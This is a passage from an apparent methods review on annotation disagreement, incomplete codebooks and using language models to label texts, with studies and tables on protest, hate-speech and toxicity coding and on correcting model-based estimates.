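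So slips can't explain all of the disagreement, and missing context probably doesn't explain the rest. The two humps could instead come from people who filled the same gap in the task definition in two ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light and told raters to use their "best judgment", because they wanted to know whether people left to themselves draw the same inferences. Researchers had argued for years about how vague the task was. In 2005, Zaenen and colleagues asked for a more precise definition, which would limit how much world knowledge a reader may use and separate what a sentence strictly implies from what it only suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did not try a stricter definition, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would have remained under one.

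Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two different labels can't both be right, when sometimes they are. Plank mentions several causes, including ambiguous texts, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers, but not badly written definitions, which also make several labels plausible. Plank accepts that telling errors from meaningful variation is an open problem, and urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels along with the final ones.

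Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, argue that the idea of "ground truth" in machine learning still rests on treating disagreement as technical noise. A large literature now treats disagreement as information instead. Xu and Jurgens cover more than 110 works, many of which train models to predict how particular annotators or groups would label a text, instead of predicting one consensus label. They trace disagreement to the data, the annotators and the task, and find that existing methods neglect the data and the task. Unclear guidelines are part of the task, so researchers have put more effort into modeling who disagrees than into finding out whether the instructions caused the disagreement.

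### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the researcher wanted from the annotators. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two styles of instruction. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, as in an opinion survey, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply the one view spelled out in the guidelines instead. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive style, and a company enforcing its content policy needs the prescriptive one.

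Under descriptive instructions, low agreement may simply show that people hold different views, although annotators' mistakes can also lower it. Under prescriptive instructions, Röttger and colleagues describe low agreement as a "call to action", because either the annotators have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

Röttger and colleagues compared the two styles in an experiment with 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two received detailed guidelines and was asked to ignore personal feelings. The other received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected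 group, or people because they belong to one. Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but annotators guessing at the same label rates would have agreed about 67% of the time, so kappa was only 0.20. The posts were also unusually contentious, because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts from an older hate-speech corpus on which the original three annotators had split two to one. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

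The group with the short definition had the instructions closest to a brief prompt. These instructions contained more than "Classify as protest: yes/no" does, and they asked about criteria rather than personal feelings. Yet these annotators agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. If so, a gap in the definition and a difference of values often explain a disagreement together, because the gap lets the difference in values affect the labels.

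The detailed guidelines, perhaps helped by the request to ignore personal feelings, removed most of the disagreement, but they did not necessarily change anyone's mind about what is hateful. Röttger and colleagues did not score the labels against a reference, so the kappa of 0.78 measures how similarly people applied the guidelines, not whether they applied them correctly.

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse and could not clearly assign two of them to either style. For one of the two, Talat and Hovy gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive. But one criterion was whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves what is problematic. If two annotators disagree about a hashtag, nobody can tell whether the disagreement is a difference of opinion or an error.

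### Repairing the instructions

In the prescriptive style, researchers can use disagreement to find the rules they forgot to write. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) does this with crowd workers and without detailed guidelines. Workers first label the items independently. Where they disagree, they explain their labels and then review one another's explanations. The system sorts the disputed items into groups of related cases, and the researcher then decides how to label each group. In the protest archive, the system might put all the strikes into one group, which the researcher could label with a single decision. Chang and colleagues report that the method produced high-quality labels. It cost more than ordinary crowd labeling, but a researcher who later changes the definition can reuse the groups without collecting new labels.

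Pradhan and colleagues had workers look for unclear cases before any labeling began. They read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", searched the internet for pictures where the answer was unclear, and briefly described each problem. The researcher then ruled on some of these cases, and the rulings became part of the instructions. The workers found ambiguities that Pradhan and colleagues had not foreseen. For example, one worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua labeled "toy dog", which taught them that the phrase can also mean a small breed.

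To measure the effect, Pradhan and colleagues gave each of three questions two possible meanings. Nine workers labeled images under each version of the instructions. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the intended meaning when the instructions had no examples, randomly chosen examples, or short descriptions of the ambiguous cases with the researcher's rulings.

| Question | What the researcher wanted | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous cases |
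|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Is there a dog? | dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 91.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | toys, statues, cartoons and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| Is there a toy dog? | small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 91.0 |
| Is there a toy dog? | stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.9 |

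Rulings on ambiguous cases helped most when the researcher wanted something that the question did not suggest. When "dog" was meant to include wolves, random examples did not improve accuracy, but rulings on the ambiguous cases raised it by about 21 points compared with no examples. The workers also extended the rulings to related cases. In that task, the instructions said that robot dogs don't count but did not mention stuffed toys, and accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22% to 100%. The experiment used only 40 images in total, and Pradhan and colleagues acted as the researcher themselves.

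A rise in agreement after a revision is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, labeled 164 papers according to what they reported about their training data. In the first round, five students labeled each paper independently, and the team met weekly to discuss disagreements and changed its labeling scheme along the way. All labelers gave the same answer in 66.67% of cases in the first round and in 84.80% in a second round under the revised scheme.

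The clearer scheme may have helped, but in the second round the labelers also saw a summary of the earlier labels, and each paper required checks from only two or more people instead of five. Two people are more likely to be unanimous than five. If each labeler independently gives the usual answer 92% of the time, five labelers will all agree on about 66% of the questions and two will agree on about 85%. That increase is close to the reported one, even with no improvement in the instructions.

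Revising the guidelines also leaves much disagreement in place. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators label about 50 items for each of seven tasks, collected their questions, and revised the guidelines to answer them. Five of the annotators then labeled 1,500 items per task. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.39 on a disease privacy task with only two categories to 0.84 on a billing task with 31. Ke and colleagues hold that the clarification ensures the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty. This is an assumption, because they did not report a second round of questions, which might have uncovered further gaps in the privacy guidelines.

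### A missing rule on implicit evaluation

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) shows how several sources of disagreement can mix in one dataset labeled for evaluative language, meaning words that express feelings or opinions. In the study, 24 linguistics students labeled the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students for each talk. They first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation. If it did, they chose among Affect (feelings), Judgement (people's behavior or character) and Appreciation (the quality of things).

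For the sentence "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do", one student chose Judgement and the other Appreciation. The sentence explicitly mentions only a miss, which is a thing, but it implies criticism of a person. The guidelines required annotators to label the "overall evaluative meaning" of a sentence but did not specify whether to go by what it states or what it implies. Imamovic and colleagues count this omission among the causes of low agreement and recommend that future guidelines resolve the ambiguity.

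Other disagreements in the same data did not come from missing rules. One speaker mentioned people who "just didn't really like the music", and a student labeled the sentence Affect, although the instructions limited Affect to the speaker's own feelings. Another student saw no evaluation in "And I remember we got really badly lost". Imamovic and colleagues attributed this oversight to tiredness, inattention or the students' different native languages.

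They reached these diagnoses by reading the sentences afterward. The students had no time to discuss and revise their labels, and nobody relabeled the talks under a guideline that covered implicit meaning. So the missing rule is a convincing explanation for the disagreement over the sentence about the miss, but we don't know how much it lowered agreement overall.

### When annotators agree and are wrong

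On the talks about entertainment, the students were among the most consistent in deciding whether a sentence was evaluative, with a kappa above 0.5. When Imamovic and colleagues added a senior researcher's labels, agreement among the three fell to what they call slight. They suggest that the students had made the same mistakes. The senior researcher may instead have had the unusual reading, since the comparison rests on one person's labels for 40 sentences. Either way, the students' agreement with each other did not show that someone else would label the sentences differently.

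Geiger and colleagues point out that agreement scores can't detect a misunderstanding that all annotators share. In the dog experiment, for example, when the researcher wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs and the instructions contained only random examples, just 15% of the labels for these animals matched that intention. The other 85% were "no dog", so the workers largely agreed with one another. They were wrong only about what the researcher wanted, since wolves aren't dogs in the ordinary sense of the word.

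Majority voting does not help here, because it assumes that errors are independent. In two of the six dog tasks, the majority of nine workers was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images. Voting also hides the disagreements that do occur. Röttger and colleagues could pick out the posts with split votes only because a record of the splits had been kept.

A new rule can also raise agreement while making the labels less useful, as a word list for offensive comments would. Suppose annotators can't agree on whether a gathering was large enough to count as a protest, and the team decides to count only articles that give a crowd figure of at least 50. Agreement will rise sharply, but a local paper that never prints crowd figures will appear to cover a town without protests. If big-city papers print crowd figures more often, protests will appear to be concentrated in big cities even if they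 weren't.

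## What a held-out test set can say about a definition

Annotators who share a misunderstanding agree with each other, so their agreement score doesn't reveal it. A held-out test set lets researchers compare a classifier's labels with the reference labels on texts that weren't used to build the classifier. When the labels differ, researchers can read the text and try to find out why.

An F1 of 0.7 on a held-out test set doesn't show why the model and the reference labels disagree. Suppose a prompted classifier answers "no" to three articles that the reference labels count as protests. The first describes a peaceful march, which the codebook clearly includes, so the model is wrong. The second is about striking bus drivers. The codebook has no rule on strikes, and the annotator and the model made different choices. In the third, a crowd burns cars. The codebook excludes riots, but the annotator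 labeled the article a protest by mistake. All three mismatches lower recall by the same amount, but they need different fixes: a better model for the march, a decision about the definition for the strike, and a corrected reference label for the riot.

### The codebook audit

Tai and Li designed their codebook audit for making this choice before a model labels the full collection. The first three of its five steps use only the development set.

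1. **Screen the categories.** A model labels the development set from the original codebook, and the researcher computes precision, recall and F1 for each category. A category needs a closer look if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the widest gap between precision and recall. High precision with low recall means that the model uses the category too rarely, and the reverse means that it uses the category too freely.
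2. **Locate the errors.** A confusion matrix, which is a table of reference labels against the model's labels, shows which categories the model mixes up.
3. **Find the source.** For each common mix-up, the researcher reads five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook and decides what went wrong.
4. **Revise the codebook.** The researcher rewrites an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the texts in step 3, and makes one change at a time.
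5. **Evaluate.** The same model labels the held-out set with each version of the codebook. Whatever the scores are, they lead to no further rewording, because a researcher who kept rewording until the score rose would be fitting the codebook to the quirks of those texts.

The third step has four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The rules clearly support the reference label | Leave the codebook alone and work on the model or prompt |
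| Reference-label issue | The rules clearly support the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels | Document the problem and leave the codebook alone |
| Codebook defect | The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but clarifying what they already mean would settle the case | Revise the entry |
| Substantive issue | Only a new rule that the existing definition doesn't imply would settle the case | Leave the decision to experts in the subject |

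If a codebook implies no answer about strikes, the missing rule is a substantive issue, which the audit would document but not resolve. The procedure is better suited to repairing badly written rules than to adding rules nobody thought of.

### A category defined by exclusion

Tai and Li first applied the audit to the Pakistani codebook on political violence, which has twelve categories. Llama 3.3 labeled 573 news reports for the diagnosis and 1,045 others for the final evaluation. Because the codebook is long, a search program selected the most relevant entries for each report. The correct entry was among them about 97% of the time, so missing entries can't explain many of the errors.

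The category "Other" had the lowest F1 on the development set, 0.404, compared with 0.597 for the next lowest. Of the 50 reports with the reference label "Other", the model labeled 21 correctly and 15 as assassinations. It also labeled 13 riots as "Other".

The codebook defined "Other" mainly by exclusion. The category covered incidents that are "not easily categorized" or whose source of violence is unclear, and annotators were to use it for events that fit nowhere else. This rule depends on the definitions of all the other categories, because if one is too broad, it will include reports that belong in "Other".

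"Assassination" was too broad in this way. Its definition required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to any dead body with gunshot wounds or similar injuries. Suppose a report describes an unidentified man found shot dead beside a road, with no known killer or motive. Under the clarification, this counts as an assassination, although nothing in the report shows that anyone deliberately targeted him.

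The first revision gave "Other" two positive conditions. A report belongs there if it says too little about the attacker and the target to support another label, or if the event fits no other category, as when unexploded ordnance injures someone. The second revision added the missing condition to "Assassination". A report of a body with wounds now counts only if it shows that the killer singled out the victim, for example by attacking a named person at home. Otherwise it goes to "Other".

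| F1 on the held-out reports | Original codebook | "Other" revised | Both revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all twelve categories | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The total gain for "Other" was 0.106 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.185). The first revision alone may have had no effect on "Other", since its interval included zero. "Riot" improved although nobody had edited its entry, probably because the clearer rule for "Other" stopped the model from labeling riots as "Other".

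The average barely changed because small losses elsewhere offset these gains. The largest was in government attacks on civilians, where recall fell from 0.33 to 0.26. So an average can hide both a repair and its side effects. It can also hide the original fault, especially if it weights categories by frequency, because only 6.5% of the reports in the full collection belong to "Other".

Tai and Li repeated the analysis with a second model, Gemma 4, to see whether the errors came from the definition's wording or from Llama. Gemma labeled nine of the "Other" reports as assassinations, and all nine were among the 15 that Llama had mislabeled in the same way. The new wording, written from Llama's errors, raised Gemma's held-out F1 for "Other" from 0.456 to 0.509. Two models can make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to the wording, but a rewording that helps both is fairly good evidence that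 the original wording was at fault.

A test set can confirm a repair to a definition only if it contains enough of the affected texts. Tai and Li give a rough calculation. Suppose the repair corrects *d* of a category's *n* test texts and introduces no new errors. Recall rises by *d*/*n*, with a standard error of about √*d*/*n*, so the gain is about √*d* standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance level, √*d* should be about 2.8, so *d* should be about eight. If a faulty rule affects 8% of a category, 100 test texts from that category are enough. If it affects 1%, as a rule about online protests might in an old news archive, the researcher needs 800.

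### Inconsistent labels or an unwritten rule?

The audit also flagged the category of government attacks on civilians, because the model found fewer than half of them. Many of the missed reports described security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. Some reports of this kind had the reference label for attacks on civilians, and others had the label for attacks on "nonstate combatants" (armed militants). Tai and Li list six examples, three with each label, and the model chose "combatants" for all six. They judged the reference labels ambiguous or inconsistent and left the codebook unchanged.

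The six labels may be more consistent than they look. In the three reports labeled as attacks on combatants, helicopters or jets carried out the attack. In the three labeled as attacks on civilians, police or security forces destroyed the buildings, and there is no mention of aircraft. The original annotators may have had an unwritten rule that an air strike counts as an attack on combatants, while pulling down a suspect's house counts as an attack on a civilian.

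Another result in the paper fits this reading. On the same 573 reports, a smaller model that Halterman and Keith had trained on the dataset's labels reached an F1 of 0.805 for attacks on civilians, while Llama with the written codebook reached 0.597. If annotators had chosen between the two labels haphazardly, a model would have had little to learn from them. Six selected examples aren't enough to show this, and a proper check would go through every report of a destroyed hideout. But if the pattern holds, the apparent problem with the labels is a gap in the codebook.

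The trained model did much worse than Llama on "Other", with an F1 of 0.232. A model trained on labels picks up unwritten rules when the labels follow them, but the labels in a catch-all category may follow very few.

### A repair that suited one model

The second case was Hunter's codebook on credit and blame after EU summits. All four categories had an F1 between 0.67 and 0.75 on the development set, so none stood out as the weakest. But the category for plain description had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.82, which meant that the model applied it too often. This led Tai and Li to find the conflict over "must" and "should". Their new wording raised the average held-out F1 from 0.651 to 0.679.

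Tai and Li then used Gemma's errors to derive a rule that counts joint credit as credit sharing. The rule helped Gemma but lowered Llama's average held-out F1 over all four categories by 0.035. They attribute the difference to Gemma's tendency to label joint credit as self-praise, which the rule corrected. Llama didn't have that tendency and instead applied the added wording too broadly.

On the development set, the same rule raised Llama's average by 0.024 and lowered Gemma's by 0.030, the reverse of the held-out result. The held-out figures deserve more weight because the development set was smaller and both changes there were within sampling error. Still, effects that change sign between samples are weak evidence about how either model interprets a rule, so this explanation is tentative.

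Even a large and stable gain would not show that a revised definition is right, as Tai and Li accept. A rule that counts demolishing a suspected militant's house as an attack on civilians could probably raise F1 on the Pakistani reports. The higher F1 would not show whether a study of state violence should count demolitions that way, because that depends on what the study is about.

### Giving people the model's instructions

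Sorting errors by reading them takes judgment, as the hideouts show. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate the sources with a formula instead. They used four tasks from education research, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student has said. Two graduate students who had not helped to make the reference labels worked from the same instructions as the model. If they often got the reference label wrong too, Xu and colleagues attributed part of the model's errors to the task:

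task-driven error = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

Xu and colleagues use a formula to separate errors driven by the task from the model's own errors. They apply it separately to near misses and to larger errors on each rating scale. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the model's own errors, while the task-driven part changed by less than 1% on each task. They conclude that a better model does little about ambiguity in the task.

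That explanation is plausible and fits Halterman and Keith's argument about conceptualization errors, but much of the result follows from the formula. Suppose people err on 10% of the texts, and a new model lowers the machine's error rate from 30% to 20%. The task-driven part then falls from 7.5% to 6.7% and the model's own part from 22.5% to 13.3%, whatever actually caused the errors. The split also doesn't depend on whether the people and the model erred on the same texts.

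Recruiting new annotators is still a good idea. If they read the instructions carefully and make the same mistakes as the model on the same texts, the instructions are probably unclear or the reference labels depend on something unwritten. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the reference labels are reliable, since mistakes are judged against them.

### A gap in the answer key

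All these methods start from a mismatch between the model and the reference labels. If the annotators worked from a codebook with a gap, and the model fills the gap the same way they did, there is no mismatch to investigate.

Suppose a team wants to study peaceful protests. In its archive, 20% of the articles report peaceful protests and 10% report violent ones, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, and the annotators count both. In a test set of 1,000 articles, 300 are labeled as protests. A model that marks only those 300 gets a perfect F1 of 1. A second model marks only the 200 peaceful protests, which is what the team wants. Its recall is two thirds and its F1 is 0.8, so the team will choose the first model.

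Setting texts aside at random doesn't help, because the same people labeled both parts of the data from the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in 14 older datasets of questions, most of them for reading comprehension or reasoning. Crowd workers wrote the questions after seeing a few examples in their instructions, and they tended to copy them. In a dataset about how long events last, every example contained the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. Across the datasets, the most common pattern in the examples appeared in 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions.

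Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the collections. The smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, and the larger ones about 3% lower. The overall test score therefore overstated how well the models handled the task as a whole. These workers wrote questions rather than labeling texts, and the models are now old. But as in the protest example, the instructions had shaped both the training and test data, so the test set did not reveal the problem.

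### Correcting a model's estimate

Social scientists often care less about single articles than about a total, such as the share of articles that report a protest. They can then use human labels to correct the model's estimate as well as to score it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs only a random sample of hand-labeled texts. In its simplest form it has three steps:

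1. Have the model label the whole archive, and compute the share it marks as protests.
2. In the hand-labeled sample, subtract the annotators' share from the model's share. The difference estimates how far the model overcounts.
3. Subtract that difference from the share in step 1.

Suppose the model marks 33% of the articles in both the archive and the sample. The corrected estimate then depends entirely on the codebook the annotators used.

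| | Codebook excludes violence | Codebook doesn't mention violence |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share in the archive | 33% | 33% |
| Model's share in the sample | 33% | 33% |
| Annotators' share in the sample | 20% | 30% |
| Correction | −13 points | −3 points |
| Corrected estimate | 20% | 30% |

When the codebook is complete, the correction removes both the model's errors and the violent protests from the estimate. When the codebook is silent on violent protests, the annotators count them too, so the correction moves the estimate only from 33% to 30% and cannot bring it to the 20% the team wanted.

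The method also gives a confidence interval, which makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Suppose the archive has 10,000 articles and the sample has 1,000. In the sample, the model marks 40 articles that the annotators don't, and misses 10 that they mark. The formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives 30% plus or minus 1.7 points, compared with 2.8 points from the hand labels alone. More labels or a better model would narrow the interval further around 30%.

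Researchers who want to compare groups need a regression. They might ask, for example, whether papers in big cities report protests more often than papers in small towns. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed that uncorrected labels can be misleading here even when they are mostly right. In one of their simulations the labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning, works as follows:

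1. Choose articles at random for experts to label, with a known chance of selection for each article.
2. Use these articles to train a program that predicts the expert's label from the model's label and other information, such as the newspaper.
3. Give every article a corrected value. For an article outside the sample, this is the program's prediction. For one in the sample, it is the prediction plus (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection.
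4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

For example, suppose the program predicts 0.8 for articles whose true label is 0, and each article has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled. An article outside the sample keeps the value 0.8, and one in the sample gets 0.8 + (0 − 0.8) / 0.1, or −7.2. A value of −7.2 makes no sense as a label, but nine values of 0.8 and one of −7.2 average exactly 0, the true label, and the errors cancel in the same way however bad the program's predictions are.

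Egami and colleagues also tried the method on existing benchmarks. On a misinformation benchmark, a model with 78% accuracy was off by an average of nine percentage points when estimating the share of texts in a category. Correcting the estimates with 100 expert labels removed practically all of that bias.

### When the human labels are wrong

Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, which Egami and colleagues list among their method's limitations. This is a problem for the team that wants only peaceful protests, but not for a researcher who wants to measure human opinion. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) mentions average human ratings of toxicity as a possible target, and annotators who give their own opinions don't need a rule for what counts as toxic.

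In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) measured what happens when the human labels contain errors. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to estimate how personal attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. They treated the combined labels of one panel of crowd workers as the truth and used other workers' labels to correct the estimate. The uncorrected estimate was off by 0.39 from the true value of −1.42. Correcting it with the workers' majority label reduced the error only to 0.33, and none of the 200 confidence intervals contained the true value.

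In Chew and Williams's own method, an expert reviews a random sample of the human labels, and the expert's verdicts are used to correct the rest. This brought the error down to about 0.01. They advise having the expert also review some texts on which the annotators agree, because otherwise a mistake they all make stays hidden. But the expert needs a definition too, and Chew and Williams state that their method can't guarantee that the expert's rules capture the concept the researchers had in mind.

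*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of using trusted labels. This could help where expert labels cost too much. But if all the measurements follow the same codebook and it lacks a rule, none of them contains that rule either.

### The incomplete codebook in a simulation

Halterman and Keith's simulation shows how much one missing rule can distort a regression. They generated 10,000 imaginary texts, of which about 14% report true protests and 5% report violent events. The outcome, which one can think of as votes against the government, rises by 1 with a true protest and falls by 5 with a violent event. Experts using the complete codebook mark only the true protests, while those using a codebook that doesn't mention violence also mark the violent events.

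The experts label 1,000 texts without error. A simulated language model labels all 10,000 from the same codebook, with random errors at a rate that Halterman and Keith vary. Halterman and Keith then correct the model's labels by design-based supervised learning, estimate the effect of a protest, and repeat the exercise 250 times. With the complete codebook, the estimates center on the true effect and vary less as the model gets more accurate. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates stay biased even as the model's error rate approaches zero.

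The settings determine the size of the bias. Under the incomplete codebook, about 19.4% of the texts count as protests: 14.4% are true protests and 5% are violent events. Their average effect is (14.4 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 19.4, or about −0.55, so peaceful protests would appear to reduce the opposition's vote when they actually increase it.

Halterman and Keith chose a missing rule that matters a great deal to the outcome. If violence had no effect on votes, the same calculation would give about 0.74, which is too low but has the right sign. The simulation shows that a gap in a codebook can reverse a finding after correction, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real studies.

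Halterman and Keith also work out what happens when the experts and the model use different definitions. The corrected estimate is still biased if the model gets the complete codebook and the experts get the incomplete one, but it is unbiased in the reverse case. The correction depends on the definition behind the human labels, not the one in the prompt. The student with the one-line prompt could therefore get the right 20% by labeling a random sample with only peaceful protests in mind. Halterman and Keith still call this an error, because nobody else could reproduce labels based on a definition the student never wrote down.

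## How a language model fills the gaps in a definition

When a prompt is only "Classify as protest: yes/no", whether riots and strikes count depends on the model's training. Replacing annotators with a prompt removes a check on the definition only if the model fills such gaps without flagging them. Most of the evidence suggests that it does, though partly because of how researchers write their prompts.

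### The model's own idea of a category

A language model learns from a very large collection of texts, in which words like "protest" and "toxic" appear in many contexts, and developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. It therefore has associations with the word "protest", much as a newspaper reader does. If a prompt gives only the category's name, those associations serve as the definition. The researcher receives a label but can't tell which idea of the category produced it, a problem Pita (2026) calls "definitional opacity" in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*.

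A vague definition is little better than a bare name. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a content moderation model, contrasts two rules on hate speech. A rule to "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" lets a model rely on general associations about what people find offensive. A rule that prohibits calls for violence, defines violence and lists the protected groups forces the model to use the rule's text, especially if the definition or the list is unusual.

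These associations can do more harm than random mistakes would. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories designed by sociologists. In ten of the categories, the best model's errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. For low educational ambition, the difference in errors between refugees and hosts was large enough to reverse the relationship a researcher would report. Ashwin and colleagues did not establish the cause of this bias, but the difficulty of the task doesn't explain it, because a classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had biased errors in only one category.

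### Asking a model what "toxic" means

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how much a model's own idea of a category differs from the researcher's. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and compared the answers with the definitions behind six datasets of online comments. Those definitions differ as much as the protest codebooks do. Some require an attack on a group of people, while another covers any disruptive behavior in a video game. The researchers scored the similarity between each answer and each definition using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

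Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition of toxicity tended to label that dataset more accurately. The partial correlation, which removes differences between the datasets, was 0.41, so closeness accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in accuracy between models on the same dataset. A model's ability to reproduce the comments from memory did not predict higher accuracy. When the prompt included the dataset's definition and four labeled examples, the correlation was 0.53, so the model's own idea of toxicity was still related to its accuracy. Closeness may not cause the accuracy, because a more capable model may both describe toxicity better and label better, and the correlation doesn't control for general ability.

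Casanova and colleagues also tested whether a fuller prompt corrects a model's labeling mistakes. Each model first labeled 1,000 texts per dataset using only the category's name. The researchers then added the definition, some labeled examples, or both, or had a program optimize the prompt. Overall, the fuller prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors from the first round. Adding just the definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%.

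Some of the remaining errors can come from the texts or the reference labels rather than from a model ignoring its instructions. Some texts were single words from game chats, such as "noob", which can't be labeled reliably without context under any definition. The reference labels may also depart from the written definitions. When the models used a hate-speech definition from a dataset of comments on Fox News articles to label other datasets, their average accuracy was 82.6%, slightly higher than with those datasets' own definitions. If accuracy can be higher with the wrong definition than with the right one, it is a poor measure of definition adherence, meaning whether labels follow the definition in the prompt.

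As a quick check, the student could ask a question like the one about toxicity, having the model define "protest" before running the prompt. If the answer mentions strikes, the student learns what an annotator's question would have revealed. But models' descriptions of themselves don't always match their behavior, so the answer only hints at how the model will label.

### Confidence under a wrong definition

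A model's low confidence might reveal a problem with the definition. Casanova and colleagues had the models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label, and tried six definitions that belonged to other datasets or to related concepts. In the table, "labels changed" refers to labels that differ from those the models gave when they had only the category's name.

| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed | Accuracy | Average confidence |
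|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the category's name | – | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| The dataset's own definition | 11.3% | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News) | 17.5% | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | 23.1% | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Toxicity (GameTox, a gaming dataset) | 15.4% | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID, a Twitter dataset) | 10.9% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 9.2% | 81.1% | 85.0% |
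| Gaming toxicity | 13.3% | 76.4% | 88.5% |

When given wrong definitions of hate speech, the models marked too few texts as hate speech under the two narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under the broadest ones, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence hardly changed and was highest under the narrowest definition.

Confidence under a wrong definition isn't necessarily a defect. An annotator who received ACLED's codebook by mistake would confidently exclude strikes, because nothing in it shows that it's the wrong codebook. Casanova and colleagues likewise interpret the scores as confidence given the instructions. It is more worrying that the models were almost as confident with no definition (the first row of the table) as with the right one, because this means a researcher can't detect a missing definition from average confidence.

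A model's confidence in individual labels is more useful. A fuller prompt corrected 51.8% of the errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, compared with 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. A researcher could therefore look for unclear rules among the less confident labels, but would miss cases where the model gives high confidence to an answer the researcher never intended.

### Definitions under the wrong names

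Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used a harsher test based on one by Halterman and Keith. They kept the text of every codebook entry but put it under a different category name, so the description of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model that follows the definitions then labels riots "assassination", while one that relies on the names still labels them "riot".

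The test used the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, the Pakistani codebook and the Manifesto Project's codebook, which sorts sentences from party platforms by policy. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, labeled 1,000 texts per codebook under each of ten rearrangements. The last column shows how often a random choice among the categories would match the definition.

| Codebook | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Matched neither | Invalid answer | Random choice |
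|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd Counting Consortium | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifesto Project | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

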